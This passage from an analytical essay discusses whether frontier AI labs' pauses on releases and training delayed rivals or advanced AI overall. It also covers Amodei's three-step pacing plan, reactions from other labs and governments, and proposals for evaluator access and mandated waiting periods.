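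It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from the pauses. The clearest case is Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During those months OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest simulated network. Anthropic's delay didn't cause this result, since OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 already, but it meant that Anthropic's lead ran out before most customers could buy Mythos.

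Anthropic may also have underestimated how close its rivals were. EM360Tech (2026) reports that in June the company expected other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, although GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April. Anthropic may have meant a broader set of skills than AISI's network tests measure. If it didn't, a company with unusually good information misjudged its own lead by many months, which is a poor sign for any policy that depends on knowing a developer's lead.

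OpenAI's September pause is less informative. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, so it must have finished nearly all the work beforehand. The pause also lasted only 11 days, far less than the usual time between a developer's major releases, so any effect would be easy to miss.

Outsiders can't confirm the dates of Anthropic's pretraining delay either. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before it sold shares to the public, gives the claim some support. In it, the company mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing finished models throughout the autumn.

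### Slowing down together

A pause by one organisation does little to delay the first arrival of advanced AI if the shared-date model is roughly right. If one of three equal organisations stops for six weeks just after the shared causes are in place, the expected first arrival comes about 12 days later. If all three stop, it comes six weeks later.

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In the shared-date model, one company can't provide that much time even by closing. If two of the three closed, the average wait would rise from three months to nine, so the world would gain only six months. This estimate may be too pessimistic if the two that close are far ahead of everyone else, as some observers think OpenAI and Anthropic are. Leading companies also help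 to set the shared date. Amodei accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a leader that slowed down might slow its followers too.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei noted that some kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult without government support.

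Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay their release to customers without delaying when developers reach advanced AI.

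Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei himself wants a slowdown only if it doesn't let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he favours chip restrictions and stronger protection against theft and distillation. In the model, these measures would lengthen Chinese developers' private delays while American developers used the time.

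Tech Trenches reports that by the end of November, Amodei wanted Congress to pass a law making every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If only one of three equal organisations stopped work for that long, the shared-date model gives a 35–48% chance that a rival would catch up in the meantime. A law that applied to all three would remove that risk between them, but developers abroad could still catch up. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability.

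Any such agreement requires each company to believe that the others are keeping to it. The evaluators could help, depending on what they share. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning that a rival is close makes a team less careful. Evidence that a rival is taking precautions, which the model doesn't include, could make a team more willing to take its own. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.
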